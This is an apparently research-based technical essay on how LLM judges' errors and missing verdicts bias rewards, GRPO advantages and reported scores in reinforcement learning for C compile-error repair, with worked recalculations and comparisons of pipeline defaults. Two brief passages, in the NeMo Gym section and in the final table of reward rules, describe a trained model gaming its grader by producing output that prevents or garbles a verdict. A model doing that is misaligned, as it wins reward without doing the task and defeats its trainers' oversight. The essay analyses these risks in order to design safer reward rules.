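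The formula needs enough labels and a judge that detects at least some of the defects. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three out-of-catalogue labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored customer transactions flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and no correction can produce an estimate from that. The compile-repair audit has plenty of labels and a capable judge, but the calculation has two other problems.

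Besides the weighting described above, the correction has a problem with patches that don't compile. These patches never reach the judge, so it can't wrongly accept them. Yet the formula subtracts an allowance for false positives as though every incorrect attempt had been judged. That includes the 13.75% of the layered model's attempts and the 10.25% of the step-scored model's that failed to compile. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are constant across everything being scored, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists as a limitation when it corrects a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The assumption fails here because the pipeline's specificity is 100% on code that doesn't compile.

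### Recalculating the improvement

There is a simpler way to correct the scores, and it avoids both problems. The calculation below uses the study's published figures, but it isn't the researchers' own. Of the patches that the judge accepts, 88% are correct. Of those that compile but aren't accepted, 8% are. Patches that don't compile contribute nothing. So the estimated share of correct repairs is

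layered model: 0.48 × 0.88 + 0.3825 × 0.08 = 0.453

step-scored model: 0.53 × 0.88 + 0.3675 × 0.08 = 0.496

The gap is 4.3 points. These rates pool all four checkpoints, but the audit also has separate counts for each model. Of the 50 accepted patches audited from each, 6 were wrong for the layered model and 5 for the step-scored one. Each model also had 4 wrongly rejected patches among its 50. With the separate counts, the step-scored model reaches 0.506 and the gap is 5.3 points.

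| Method | Layered model | Step-scored model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 48.0% | 53.0% | 5.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, as Li and colleagues applied it | 45.5% | 51.7% | 6.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen on compiled patches only, unweighted rates | 47.5% | 53.2% | 5.7 |
| Accuracy of each verdict, pooled counts | 45.3% | 49.6% | 4.3 |
| Accuracy of each verdict, separate counts | 45.3% | 50.6% | 5.3 |

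The third row separates the effects of the two problems. Leaving out the uncompiled attempts reduces the gap from 6.2 to 5.7 points, and then using the right weights reduces it to 4.3. The Rogan–Gladen formula itself is fine, because applying it to compiled patches with each model's reweighted sensitivity and specificity gives exactly the fourth row.

Lee and colleagues would normally advise against relying on how often each verdict is correct. That rate changes with the share of correct outputs, as it did for GPT-5.2's rejections, while sensitivity and specificity need not. This is a good reason not to apply the 88% to another model, but it matters less here because the audited patches are a sample of the outputs whose scores need correcting.

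The improvement therefore remains, but it is smaller than the published correction suggests. Li and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which uses only the samples where the two models had different results. The step-scored model alone succeeded on 36 samples and the layered model alone on 16, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.006). But the test assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, so it can't show whether the judge was more lenient towards one of the models.

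The audit is too small to rule this out, although the researchers say it does because 5 wrong acceptances out of 50 and 6 out of 50 don't differ significantly. On the pooled figures, the gap would disappear if 20% of the step-scored model's accepted patches were wrong instead of 12%. The audit's estimate for that model is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%, which includes 20%. A real improvement is still the most likely explanation, because the judge's agreement with the reviewers hardly varied between checkpoints (89 to 91 patches out of 100). A firm answer would take several times as many labels.

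A comparison between two models can come out wrong when the judge is more lenient towards one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 13 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so a single set of rates couldn't describe both, and dividing by a small J magnified the error.

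The compile-repair comparison is much safer than this because its J is close to 0.8, which magnifies errors by only about a quarter, and its two models share most of their training. Still, Fiedler found a milder form of the problem on mathematics questions, even though the diagnostics looked favourable. The two models were nearly tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the judge. He recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. He also suggests the PPI++ estimator, which starts from the human labels for one model and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It did better in most of his tests, though in biology it overstated Gemma's lead.

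### Repeatability

We can test a judge more cheaply, without human labels, by giving it the same output several times and seeing whether its verdict changes. A judge is repeatable if it usually gives the same verdict on the same input. Language models often aren't perfectly repeatable, because they generate words partly at random.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the judge used in Agent World Model, a system that generates simulated applications, such as shops and booking services, for training AI agents. The judge decides whether an agent completed its task by reading what the agent did and the output of a program that compares the application's database before and after. The researchers had three models judge each of 100 attempts by an agent in training, five times per model.

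| Judge | Pairs of verdicts that agree | Attempts with at least one dissenting verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 88.1% | 23.7% |

The last column, which Wang and colleagues call the "reward flip rate", is the share of attempts on which at least one of the five verdicts differed from the majority. It is not the chance that a single reward is wrong or differs from the majority. Together the two columns imply that about 3% of GPT-5.1's individual verdicts went against its own majority, and about 7% of Qwen's.

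These figures cover only the distinction between "completed" and everything else. The full judge chooses among four labels, which also cover partial completion, mistakes by the agent and faults in the environment. A judge tends to be less repeatable when it has to make finer distinctions, and agreement between pairs of GPT-5.1's verdicts fell to 91.2% with the four labels.

The results do not establish that the judge is reliable enough for training, although Wang and colleagues treat them as evidence that it is. Conflicting verdicts on the same attempt prove that a judge makes errors, because one of them must be wrong, but consistent verdicts do not prove that it is accurate. A judge that accepts every patch is perfectly repeatable and has a J of zero. A code judge that sees only the `withdraw` function might wrongly reject the relocated limit check five times out of five.

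For the same reason, taking the majority of five verdicts removes only the errors that vary from one call to the next. Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, but the two Qwen judges that accepted many of the same altered theorems show that different models can miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so their test can't measure how often a judge was wrong when all its verdicts agreed. The compile-repair study's audit measures Kimi-K2.5's accuracy, but not how often its verdict on the same patch would change between calls.

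### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers patches with a verdict of "consistent" or "inconsistent" and has no category for patches without one. The recalculation above has no such category either, and counts a compiled patch as rejected whenever the judge didn't accept it. If a tenth of the layered model's patches counted this way never received a verdict, and half of that tenth were correct, the model's true score would be 1.6 points higher than the estimate. The study doesn't report how many patches had no verdict.

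Missing verdicts were probably less common in the audited outputs than in training. The pipeline retries a semantic check up to five times during evaluation but only twice during training, so a brief server problem is more likely to leave a training patch without a verdict. Missing verdicts may also have affected the repeatability test. Shares of exactly 100 attempts would be whole percentages, but GPT-5.1's is 9.2% and Qwen's is 23.7%, so the count must exclude some attempts, perhaps because a judge didn't return five usable verdicts.

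The training builds also differ from the evaluation builds because the researchers removed the easiest builds from the training set, to avoid groups in which all eight attempts succeed. More patches are wrong on harder builds, so even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, more than 12% of its acceptances may be mistakes.

An audit also describes the model only at one checkpoint. As training continues, the model writes different patches, and some may contain previously rare or absent mistakes that the judge handles badly. Fifty accepted patches per checkpoint is a small sample for noticing this early. If a new kind of bad patch makes up 2% of everything the judge accepts, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 will be of that kind.

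## When no verdict arrives: failed and skipped checks

Suppose the model correctly repairs the withdrawal function with `check_limit(a, amount)`, and the code compiles. Before the patch can earn a reward of 1, it has to reach the judge's server, the judge has to write an answer, and a program has to find the verdict in it. If any step fails, the verdict will be missing even though the patch is correct.

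A verdict can be missing because a check failed, meaning the pipeline called the judge but got no usable answer, or because the check was skipped, meaning the pipeline never called the judge. Retrying a failed check often produces a verdict. A skipped check usually results from a rule in the pipeline, so it will happen again in the same circumstances.

### Failed checks

The table gives the common causes, with invented examples for the correct withdrawal repair.

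| Cause | Example | Does asking again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The judge's server is busy and doesn't answer within a minute | Usually |
| Rate limit | The provider rejects the request because too many arrived at once | Yes, after a pause |
| Server error | The server crashes, or the access key has expired | After a crash, but not with an expired key |
| Cut-off answer | The judge discusses every caller of `withdraw` and reaches its token limit before the verdict | Sometimes |
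| Unreadable answer | The judge writes "these look equivalent to me", but the software expects the word "consistent" | Sometimes |
| Refusal | The judge takes code that moves money for an attempt at fraud | Rarely |

Timeouts, rate limits and server errors usually have little to do with the patch. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge Verification*, a tutorial for NeMo Gym, lists an overloaded judge as the likely cause of timeouts in large batches and a wrong server name or setting as the likely cause of server errors. Cut-off answers, unreadable answers and refusals depend on what the judge reads and writes, so some patches are more likely to cause them than others.

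Judges that reason at length before answering can reach their token limit before giving a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models on checking mathematical solutions step by step, using 2,000 difficult examples. Many of the replies contained no verdict that software could extract. Some judges used the wrong format or began solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Others kept reconsidering until they hit the token limit, or repeated themselves endlessly. With one 14-billion-parameter judge, the accurate replies were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens, while the inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000.

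These were small or early reasoning models, and a stronger judge such as Kimi-K2.5 probably gives unusable replies less often. The problem also seems to be partly habit. After brief training on 1,000 well-formed examples, every judge but one gave fewer unusable replies, and the smallest gained more than 70 points on a 100-point accuracy measure, which suggests that many of its earlier failures had more to do with the format of its replies than with mathematics.

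Code can also cause formatting problems. In the compile-repair study, the judge must return only strict JSON, a text format with named fields. The verdict comes first, followed by a confidence score, an analysis and a list of differences. In JSON, a quotation mark inside a text needs a backslash in front of it, and C code is full of quotation marks. If the judge copies a line such as `printf("denied\n")` into its analysis without adding these backslashes, the JSON is invalid and a strict parser will reject the whole reply, including the verdict. The parser will also reject a reply that breaks off in the list of differences, even though the verdict is already complete. The format also has two fields for the verdict, and Li and colleagues don't say what the pipeline does if the two fields contradict each other.

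A parser can also record a verdict other than the judge's final one. In NVIDIA's refusal example, the software uses the first label it finds, so if the judge's written reasoning mentions "refused" before the final answer of "complied", the software records a refusal. This mistake is harder to notice than an unreadable answer because the log shows a normal verdict. NVIDIA recommends removing the reasoning before searching for a label.

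### What retries can fix

The compile-repair pipeline makes up to three calls per check in training (two retries) and up to six in evaluation (five retries). Retrying works very well when failures are independent. If each call has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. For a group of eight compiled patches, the chance of at least one missing verdict falls from 57% with a single call per check to 0.8% with up to three.

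Retries do nothing for an input that always exceeds the judge's limit. It fails on the first call, the third and the hundredth. Real failures are probably a mixture, so suppose that 2% of patches are always too long and that the other 98% fail 10% of the time:

| Calls | Patches without a verdict | Share of these that are always too long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 95% |
| 6 | 2.0% | almost 100% |

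The first two retries remove most of the missing verdicts, and the next three barely help. Missing verdicts are mostly random after one call, but nearly all of those that remain after three calls are for long patches.

Server outages fall between these two extremes. The pipeline waits longer before each new call, a method called exponential backoff. The study doesn't give the waiting times, but if the first wait is one second and each later wait is twice as long, the two retries in training cover 3 seconds and the five in evaluation cover 31, not counting the calls themselves. A ten-second outage would then make a check fail in training but not in evaluation. It could also affect many patches at once, since each training batch contains 64 attempts (eight for each of eight build failures). Training with step scores adds to the load on the judge, Kimi-K2.5, because it also grades the individual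 steps of attempts that compile.

A retry is more likely to fix an unreadable answer when the judge's replies vary. NVIDIA's example sets the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word at each point. The verdicts are then more repeatable, but a judge that has answered in the wrong format will probably do so again.

### Skipped checks

The most common reason to skip a semantic check is that the code didn't compile. Skipping the check is harmless if the code is at fault, but a build can also fail because the machine ran out of memory or time. The compile-repair pipeline therefore distinguishes between errors in the code, timeouts, memory shortages, system limits and faults in the environment.

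Another reason is that the attempt ended abnormally. The pipeline skips both the final build and the semantic check if:

- the whole conversation reaches 40,000 tokens;
- a single step reaches 8,000 tokens;
- two compiler calls in a row time out;
- the container fails to start, or something interrupts the model.

In all these cases the attempt gets a reward of 0, and the pipeline masks it by removing its tokens from the training loss, so they produce no gradient. The same applies if the final build runs out of time or memory. If the model repeats the same stretch of text more than 30 times or makes more than five tool calls in one turn, the attempt also gets 0, but its last turn stays in the training loss as a penalty. An attempt that uses up its 50 steps counts as ending normally, and its code goes on to the final build.

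Li and colleagues report how attempts ended late in training, which gives a rough idea of how common abnormal endings were. The step-scored model declared itself finished in 84.2% of its attempts and ran out of steps in 1.4%. The remaining 14.4% ended in some other way. This remainder was 18.0% for the layered model and 19.2% for the model with a binary reward. Not all of these attempts skipped the check, because an agent that stops calling tools also counts as having ended normally, but abnormal endings probably left a noticeable share of attempts unjudged.

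The study also mentions skipped checks on code that did compile, without explaining when they occur. Failed builds and abnormal endings can't be the reason, since both lead to a reward of 0. Plausibly, the input was too long. The reference repairs change at most 378 lines, but an agent that recreates a whole file instead of editing it can produce a very large patch.

Programs handle overlong inputs differently. If the program counts the tokens and doesn't send the request, the check is skipped. If it sends the request and the server rejects it, the check fails, and the pipeline wastes its retries. The program might also shorten the input to fit, and the judge would then return a normal-looking verdict based on only part of the patch.

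### Verdicts without an examination

A judge sometimes gives a clear verdict that the evidence doesn't support, because there was nothing to assess or because the judge didn't examine the material. The software still receives a usable answer, so this isn't strictly a missing verdict, and the error log doesn't record it.

In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a benchmark of 233 tasks for AI agents. In pilot runs, their judge had given credit for empty outputs, runs in which the agent did nothing of substance, and runs that never produced the required file. The researchers then checked their main results in two stages. First, fixed rules flagged positive scores for runs with little sign of work, using features such as whether the agent had used a tool or written a file. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the full record of each flagged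 run and decided whether anything in it supported the score.

The rules flagged 182 of the 4,096 runs that the first judge helped score. The second judge found that 143 of the scores for those 182 runs were unsupported, or 3.5% of the 4,096.

In 86 of the 143 cases, the agent had looped until it ran out of context, and the judge gave it credit for the unfinished task. In 26, the judge treated the reference answer in its own instructions as the agent's answer. One agent, for example, had to find two anomalies in a table and reported that there were none, but the judge credited it with finding both. In another 20 cases, the agent had written text that looked like a command without running anything. Seven outputs were incomplete or garbled, and four runs had timed out.

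The true rate may be higher than 3.5%, because the rules detect only runs with little sign of work and could miss an agent that was busy throughout but achieved nothing. But the figure also depends on the second judge being right. As a check, human experts scored 100 of the runs. Correcting the unsupported scores reduced the average difference from the experts' scores from 0.098 to 0.049, on a scale of 0 to 1, so these rare cases accounted for about half of the first judge's error.

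The first judge may have made some of its mistakes because it received only a summary of what the agent had done, along with the final files, while the second judge received the whole record. A better judge given the same summary might have made some of the same mistakes.

The unsupported credit also went mostly to the weaker models. Of the 143 cases, 124 came from the 12 models the researchers ran on their own hardware and 19 from the 30 commercial models. That is about 4.6% of the local models' runs and 0.3% of the commercial models' runs. An uncorrected comparison would therefore make the local models look closer to the commercial ones than they are.

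The compile-repair prompt shows the judge the generated patch and then the reference, so its judge could also confuse the two. An empty patch normally never reaches the judge, because it leaves the original error in place and the build fails. But the build wouldn't catch a patch whose middle was cut out when it was passed to the judge. In the study's human audit, a case like this would have looked like any other wrong verdict.

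### The compile-repair rule

The earlier table of the layered reward listed only the outcomes with a verdict. The complete rule is:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't compile | 0 |
| The attempt ended abnormally, or the final build ran out of time or memory | 0, with all or most of the attempt masked |
| The code compiles, and the judge finds it inconsistent | 0.5 |
| The code compiles, but the check failed after every retry | 0.5 |
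| The code compiles, but the pipeline skipped the check | 0.5 |
| The code compiles, and the judge finds it consistent | 1 |

There is a reasonable case for the 0.5. The patch compiled, so it keeps the credit for that, but it gets none for consistency because nothing has confirmed it. The rule is cautious in that a server failure can never turn a bad patch into a full success.

However, 0.5 is also the lowest reward this pipeline gives to compiled code, so an incorrect patch without a verdict still gets the right reward by luck. On the earlier recalculation, about half of the layered model's compiled patches in the evaluation were correct. If verdicts go missing equally often for correct and incorrect patches, about half of the missing verdicts lead to a wrong reward, and all of these errors are false negatives.

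The study gives no count of missing verdicts, but about 30% of attempts in one stretch of training got a reward of 0.5. The study describes these as repairs that compile but are semantically incomplete, although its reward rule also gives 0.5 to every compiled patch without a verdict. So at most about 30% of attempts in that stretch compiled and then received no verdict. The real share is probably far lower, since random failures rarely happen on all three calls, but the published results can't rule out a few percent.

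The pipeline doesn't separate these cases, which is odd because elsewhere it avoids penalizing the model for technical faults. It masks an attempt if the final build runs out of memory, but if the judge's server is down a moment later, the attempt stays in the training data with the reward of a rejected patch. The pipeline also has a neutral fallback for when it asks the same judge, Kimi-K2.5, to score individual steps. If the judge returns no valid scores, every step keeps its normal weight. An outcome reward has no equally obvious neutral value, which may be why the researchers kept the credit for compiling.

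### Other software, other defaults

NVIDIA's toolkit treats a failed call to the judge as "a distinct outcome, not a wrong answer", according to *nemo_gym.judge*, the documentation of the code that handles judge failures. If the call times out or the server rejects it, the software labels the result "judge_failed" and writes it to a separate file. These results don't count towards the average scores, and the software can retry them when the run resumes.

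If the judge's answer arrives but can't be read, however, the toolkit counts it as a wrong answer. Of the six causes above, timeouts, rate limits and server errors go into the separate file. Cut-off answers, unreadable answers and refusals generally count against the model being trained, although the judge wrote them. If the judge returns nothing at all, the treatment varies by task.

This line is easy to program, because the software only has to check whether a reply arrived. It may also help because garbled output from the trained model can confuse the judge, and if unreadable verdicts didn't count, the model would avoid a bad grade by producing such output. But the correct withdrawal repair would also get no credit if the judge ran out of tokens while discussing it.

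Even a "judge_failed" result carries a reward of 0. The label keeps this zero out of the evaluation scores, but a training program that reads only the reward would treat the output as wrong.

NVIDIA also warns programmers to apply the failure label only to errors from the judge call, not to errors in the scoring code around it. Otherwise, a bug in the code that assembles the prompt would look like a judge failure. Someone might then spend a day investigating the server, or let the software retry a request that can never succeed.

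The example in NVIDIA's tutorial, written for version 0.2 of the toolkit, handles the same events differently. It scores a verdict as 1 or 0, and a failed call or an unreadable answer from the judge as 0.5. If the model in training returns an empty answer, the program sensibly skips the judge and assigns 0.

This 0.5 means something very different from the one in the compile-repair study. It is midway between the rewards for the two real verdicts, so it favours neither. No real verdict gets 0.5, so anyone can count the missing verdicts by counting the rewards of 0.5. This doesn't work in the compile-repair study, where a rejection also gets 0.5.

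*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026), a study of C++ training, goes further in keeping technical faults from affecting the model. It used tests instead of a judge, but tests can also fail to produce a result. When the fault lies in the test environment, the study's software gives the sample the average score of the valid samples in its group, so that the fault counts neither for nor against it. If a group has no valid samples, every sample in it gets 0. The software also keeps the original reward and the error flags so that the researchers can check later what happened.

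Their software also checks apparent successes. In one exercise, the tests record the outcomes of twelve checks, followed by a marker with a random code that is new for each run. If a program seems to pass but the record is missing, the software reports a technical fault instead of a success. The verifier also runs a reference solution and gives a positive reward only if this succeeds too, because when a known correct program fails, the problem is probably in the environment.

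| Software | The call or test run fails | The result arrives but is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Compile-repair pipeline (compiled code) | 0.5, the same as a rejection | 0.5, the same as a rejection |
| NeMo Gym's judge code | 0, with a failure label that keeps it out of the scores | Counts as a wrong answer |
| NeMo Gym's tutorial example | 0.5, midway between the verdicts | 0.5, midway between the verdicts |
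| C++ training with tests | Average of the group's valid samples | Average of the group's valid samples |

The same server fault can therefore count as a rejection, a half-success or no evidence, depending on which program handles it. Readers can't tell which applies if a paper reports only that "a language model judged the outputs". The defaults differ even within one toolkit. According to NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice, a reward stuck at 0 probably means the judge's labels don't match the ones the software expects. In the tutorial's example, the same mistake would produce a reward stuck at 0.5.

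### The effect on reported scores

Missing verdicts also affect published scores. Counting them as failures can make a score too low, as in the earlier recalculation, but the error has a limit. If the judge accepted a share s of the outputs and gave no verdict on a share m, the score with a complete set of verdicts would lie between s and s + m.

The step-scored model's score in the compile-repair study is 53%. If 2% of its attempts compiled but had no verdict, complete verdicts would have given a score between 53% and 55%. If the judge had accepted these patches as often as the other compiled ones, the score would be about 54.2%. If they were mostly long, messy patches, it would be closer to 53%. (This concerns only what the judge would have said. Its wrong verdicts are a separate source of error.)

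Leaving out cases with no verdict, as NeMo Gym does with failed calls, isn't always better than counting them as failures. If a model makes 1,000 attempts and 100 produce patches too long for the judge, which accepts 540 of the other 900, leaving out the long patches gives a score of 60%. But if only 10 of the long patches are good, the model's real score is 55%, and counting the missing verdicts as failures would have given 54%. Leaving them out works well when the cause is random server faults, because the remaining outputs are then a fair sample. It works badly when difficult outputs are more likely to end up without a verdict.

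Missing verdicts can shift a comparison between two models in either direction. The layered model scored 48%, 5 points below the step-scored one. If 2% of each model's attempts had no verdict, the gap with complete verdicts could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points. The gap would close entirely only if at least 5% of the layered model's attempts had no verdict and the judge would have accepted nearly all of them. That seems unlikely when the pipeline makes at most six calls.

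The published figures alone are consistent with a much higher score. In the evaluation, 38.25% of the layered model's attempts compiled but were not accepted. Any of these could in principle be missing a verdict, so the upper limit on the model's score is 86.25%. This limit is not a realistic estimate of the score. The only other number needed for a useful limit is the count of patches that compiled but never got a verdict, which the pipeline's logs may well contain.

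## How a missing verdict changes the reward and the update

A missing verdict changes a published score by at most one sample. In training, it affects all eight samples in its group, because GRPO calculates each sample's advantage from the whole group's rewards.

The groups below are invented examples, not data from a training run. Their advantages come from applying the GRPO formula to the compile-repair study's layered reward, dividing by the population standard deviation. Some software divides by the sample standard deviation instead. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) points out that this rescales the update without changing its sign.

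### A hard group

The group from the first section has two correct repairs, three compile-only patches and three patches that don't compile. If the judge correctly assesses all five compiled patches, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0. Suppose instead that the semantic check returns no verdict for one or both correct repairs, and the pipeline gives each unchecked repair 0.5.

| Patch | All verdicts arrive | Second repair unchecked | Both repairs unchecked |
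|---|---|---|---|
| First correct repair | +1.44 | +1.89 | +0.77 |
| Second correct repair | +1.44 | +0.38 | +0.77 |
| Each compile-only patch | +0.16 | +0.38 | +0.77 |
| Each patch that doesn't compile | −1.12 | −1.13 | −1.29 |

When one verdict is missing, the unchecked repair loses about three quarters of its advantage, and the advantage of the three compile-only patches more than doubles. When two are missing, the compile-only patches share the highest advantage in the group, and the update reinforces them almost five times as strongly as it should, even if the judge assessed all three perfectly.

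Whether the update reinforces compile-only patches depends on a simple count. Their advantage is positive when the group's mean reward is below 0.5. If c attempts get 1, p get 0.5 and z get 0, the mean is

(c + p/2) / (c + p + z)

and this is below 0.5 exactly when c is smaller than z. Compile-only patches therefore become more likely whenever zeros outnumber ones. Each missing verdict on a correct repair that the judge would have accepted lowers c by one, so a single one can turn a neutral update into a positive one, and two can turn a penalty into reinforcement.

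The layered reward's middle tier gives some protection against a missing verdict by keeping the second repair's advantage positive. Under the binary reward that Li and colleagues also tried, a missing verdict in the same group would lower that advantage from +1.73 to −0.38, and the model would learn to avoid that repair.

### An easy group

This protection disappears when every attempt compiles. Suppose a group has seven correct repairs and one compile-only patch. With all the verdicts, each correct repair has an advantage of +0.38 and the compile-only patch has −2.65. If one correct repair has no verdict, the group has six rewards of 1 and two of 0.5. The other six correct repairs now get an advantage of +0.58 each, and the unchecked repair gets −1.73, the same as the compile-only patch. The update pushes the model away from the unchecked correct repair three times as strongly as it pushes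 towards each of the other six.

The 0.5 no longer works as partial credit because nothing in the group scored lower. After normalization, rewards of 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The standard deviation is also small when nearly all the rewards are equal. For a group of N binary rewards of which k are 1, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

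σ = √[(k/N)(1 − k/N)]

which is largest when the group is evenly split and shrinks towards zero as the group becomes uniform. Dividing by a small number makes the odd one out stand out more.

If all eight repairs are correct, the group should produce no update. If a server fault leaves one repair without a verdict, that repair gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the fault causes the whole update.

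Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. A missing verdict then lowers a correct repair's advantage by 0.44 in every group of eight (0.5 × 7/8), however well the other attempts did. With the division, the drop is 1.06 in the hard group, 2.11 in the group with seven correct repairs and 2.65 in the group with eight. A smaller step size can compensate for the overall scale but not for these differences between groups. Groups in which all or nearly all repairs are correct also become more common as the model improves, so the same rate of missing verdicts probably does more damage later in training.

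### The effect on Youden's J

Over many groups, missing verdicts lower the judge's J. Let s be the share of correct patches that the judge accepts and f the share of incorrect ones, so that J = s − f. Suppose a share m of verdicts goes missing regardless of whether the patch is correct. If the software counts a missing verdict as a rejection, both shares shrink by the same factor:

J′ = (1 − m)s − (1 − m)f = (1 − m)J

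If it counts a missing verdict as an acceptance, both shares also gain m, which cancels:

J′ = [(1 − m)s + m] − [(1 − m)f + m] = (1 − m)J

Any other fixed reward also cancels, including the 0.5 in NVIDIA's tutorial. (In the layered reward, the average gap between correct and incorrect compiled patches is J/2, since the two verdicts are only 0.5 apart.)

For the judge from the first section (s = 0.9, f = 0.2), losing 10% of verdicts lowers J from 0.70 to 0.63, whether the pipeline counts the missing verdicts as rejections or as acceptances. But the first rule makes the pipeline reject 19% of correct patches and accept 18% of incorrect ones, compared with 9% and 28% under the second.

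A false rejection does the most damage in groups where nearly every repair is correct, like the easy group above. The update then mostly shifts probability from one correct repair to others, which reduces variety more than accuracy. False acceptances are most harmful when correct repairs are rare. If a group has one correct repair and seven compile-only patches, the correct repair should have an advantage of +2.65. If one compile-only patch also gets a reward of 1 because its check failed, both have an advantage of +1.73, and the update reinforces the wrong repair as strongly as the correct one.

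The equality also breaks down when correct and incorrect patches lose their verdicts at different rates. For the same judge:

| Verdicts that go missing | J if missing counts as rejection | J if missing counts as acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% of all verdicts | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20% of those on correct patches only | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 20% of those on incorrect patches only | 0.74 | 0.54 |

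J can even rise when only incorrect patches lose their verdicts, because counting a missing verdict as a rejection is then usually right. To tell which rule does less harm, we need to know which patches are missing verdicts, not just how many.

### Missing at random and not at random

The statistician Donald Rubin supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on information we have. They are not missing at random if that chance still depends on the missing value itself after we account for that information. The name "missing at random" is misleading because the gaps can follow a very regular pattern. When values are missing purely by chance, statisticians call them "missing completely at random".

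If a server drops one request in ten regardless of content, the verdicts are missing completely at random. If the judge times out more often on long patches, but correct and incorrect patches of the same length time out equally often, the verdicts are missing at random given length, which the pipeline can record. But a correct repair that takes an unusual approach may need more reasoning than a compile-only patch of the same length, because the judge has to work out whether the repair matches the reference. Correct repairs would then lose more verdicts than incorrect ones of the same length, and the verdicts would not be missing at random.

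This distinction determines whether a score can be corrected for missing verdicts. Suppose 60 of 100 long patches have verdicts, and the judge accepted 30 of those 60. If the other 40 verdicts are missing at random given length, the judge would have accepted about 20 of those patches. If they aren't, the right number can't be calculated from length and the existing verdicts, so someone has to obtain at least some of the missing ones.

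A training pipeline with a fixed reward for unchecked patches makes no such correction, so verdicts missing at random can bias it too. Suppose the judge above loses no verdicts on short patches but 30% of those on long ones. With 0.5 for an unchecked patch, the average rewards are:

- short correct repair: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95
- long correct repair: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.815
- short compile-only patch: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

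The model therefore learns to prefer short repairs. This may be welcome, since the compile-repair prompt asks for minimal changes, but it is harmful for build errors that only a long repair can fix. If more than 78% of the verdicts on long repairs are missing, a short compile-only patch gets a higher average reward than a long correct repair, even though the judge is as accurate as before whenever it answers.

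The compile-repair study doesn't break down missing verdicts by patch length, so it can't confirm or rule out this pattern. The judges that Khalifa and colleagues tested often ran out of tokens, which is indirect evidence that the pattern could occur, because a long or unusual patch gives a judge more to reason about.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) gives a clearer case of missing verdicts that depend on the output. It tests rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. One checker compares numbers and returns "inapplicable" for percentages, intervals and sets. In a sample of 5,556 answers labelled by people, chosen to cover different answer forms, it gave a verdict on 30.9%, and 98.2% of those verdicts were correct. A checker that requires an exact text match gave a verdict on every answer, and 75.9% of its verdicts were correct. These two accuracies describe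 different sets of answers, so they can't be compared directly. A code judge that times out on hard patches would likewise look better than it is, because its accuracy would be measured only on the patches it judged.

Xin also found that a checker's errors cluster. Across 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model, errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, since all eight answers respond to the same problem.

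Missing verdicts on code probably cluster too. The judge's prompts for one group contain the same error log and reference repair, and if these are very long, all eight checks may fail together. Losing 10% of verdicts affects 57% of groups if the losses are independent, but only 10% if whole groups are lost at a time. A group without any verdicts has eight equal rewards and produces no update, which wastes the attempts but doesn't rank a correct repair below an equally good one. The damage therefore depends on how missing verdicts are distributed across groups as well as on their average rate.

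### Choosing a rule for an unchecked patch

The software needs a rule for handling a patch that has no verdict. The table shows six such rules applied to the hard group when one of its two correct repairs is unchecked.

| Rule | Unchecked correct repair | Other correct repair | Each compile-only patch | Each patch that doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct verdict, for comparison* | +1.44 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
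| Reward of 0 | −0.90 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Reward of 0.5 | +0.38 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Reward of 1 | +1.44 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| Mean of the other seven rewards | 0 | +1.96 | +0.44 | −1.09 |
| Reward of 0, then masking | no update | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Removal before normalization | no update | +1.84 | +0.41 | −1.02 |

A reward of 1 looks perfect only because the unchecked patch happens to be correct. If one of the compile-only patches had lost its verdict instead, this rule would give it +1.15 when it should get +0.16. The rule also gives full reward to anything that reliably prevents a verdict, so it is the riskiest choice when verdicts aren't missing completely at random.

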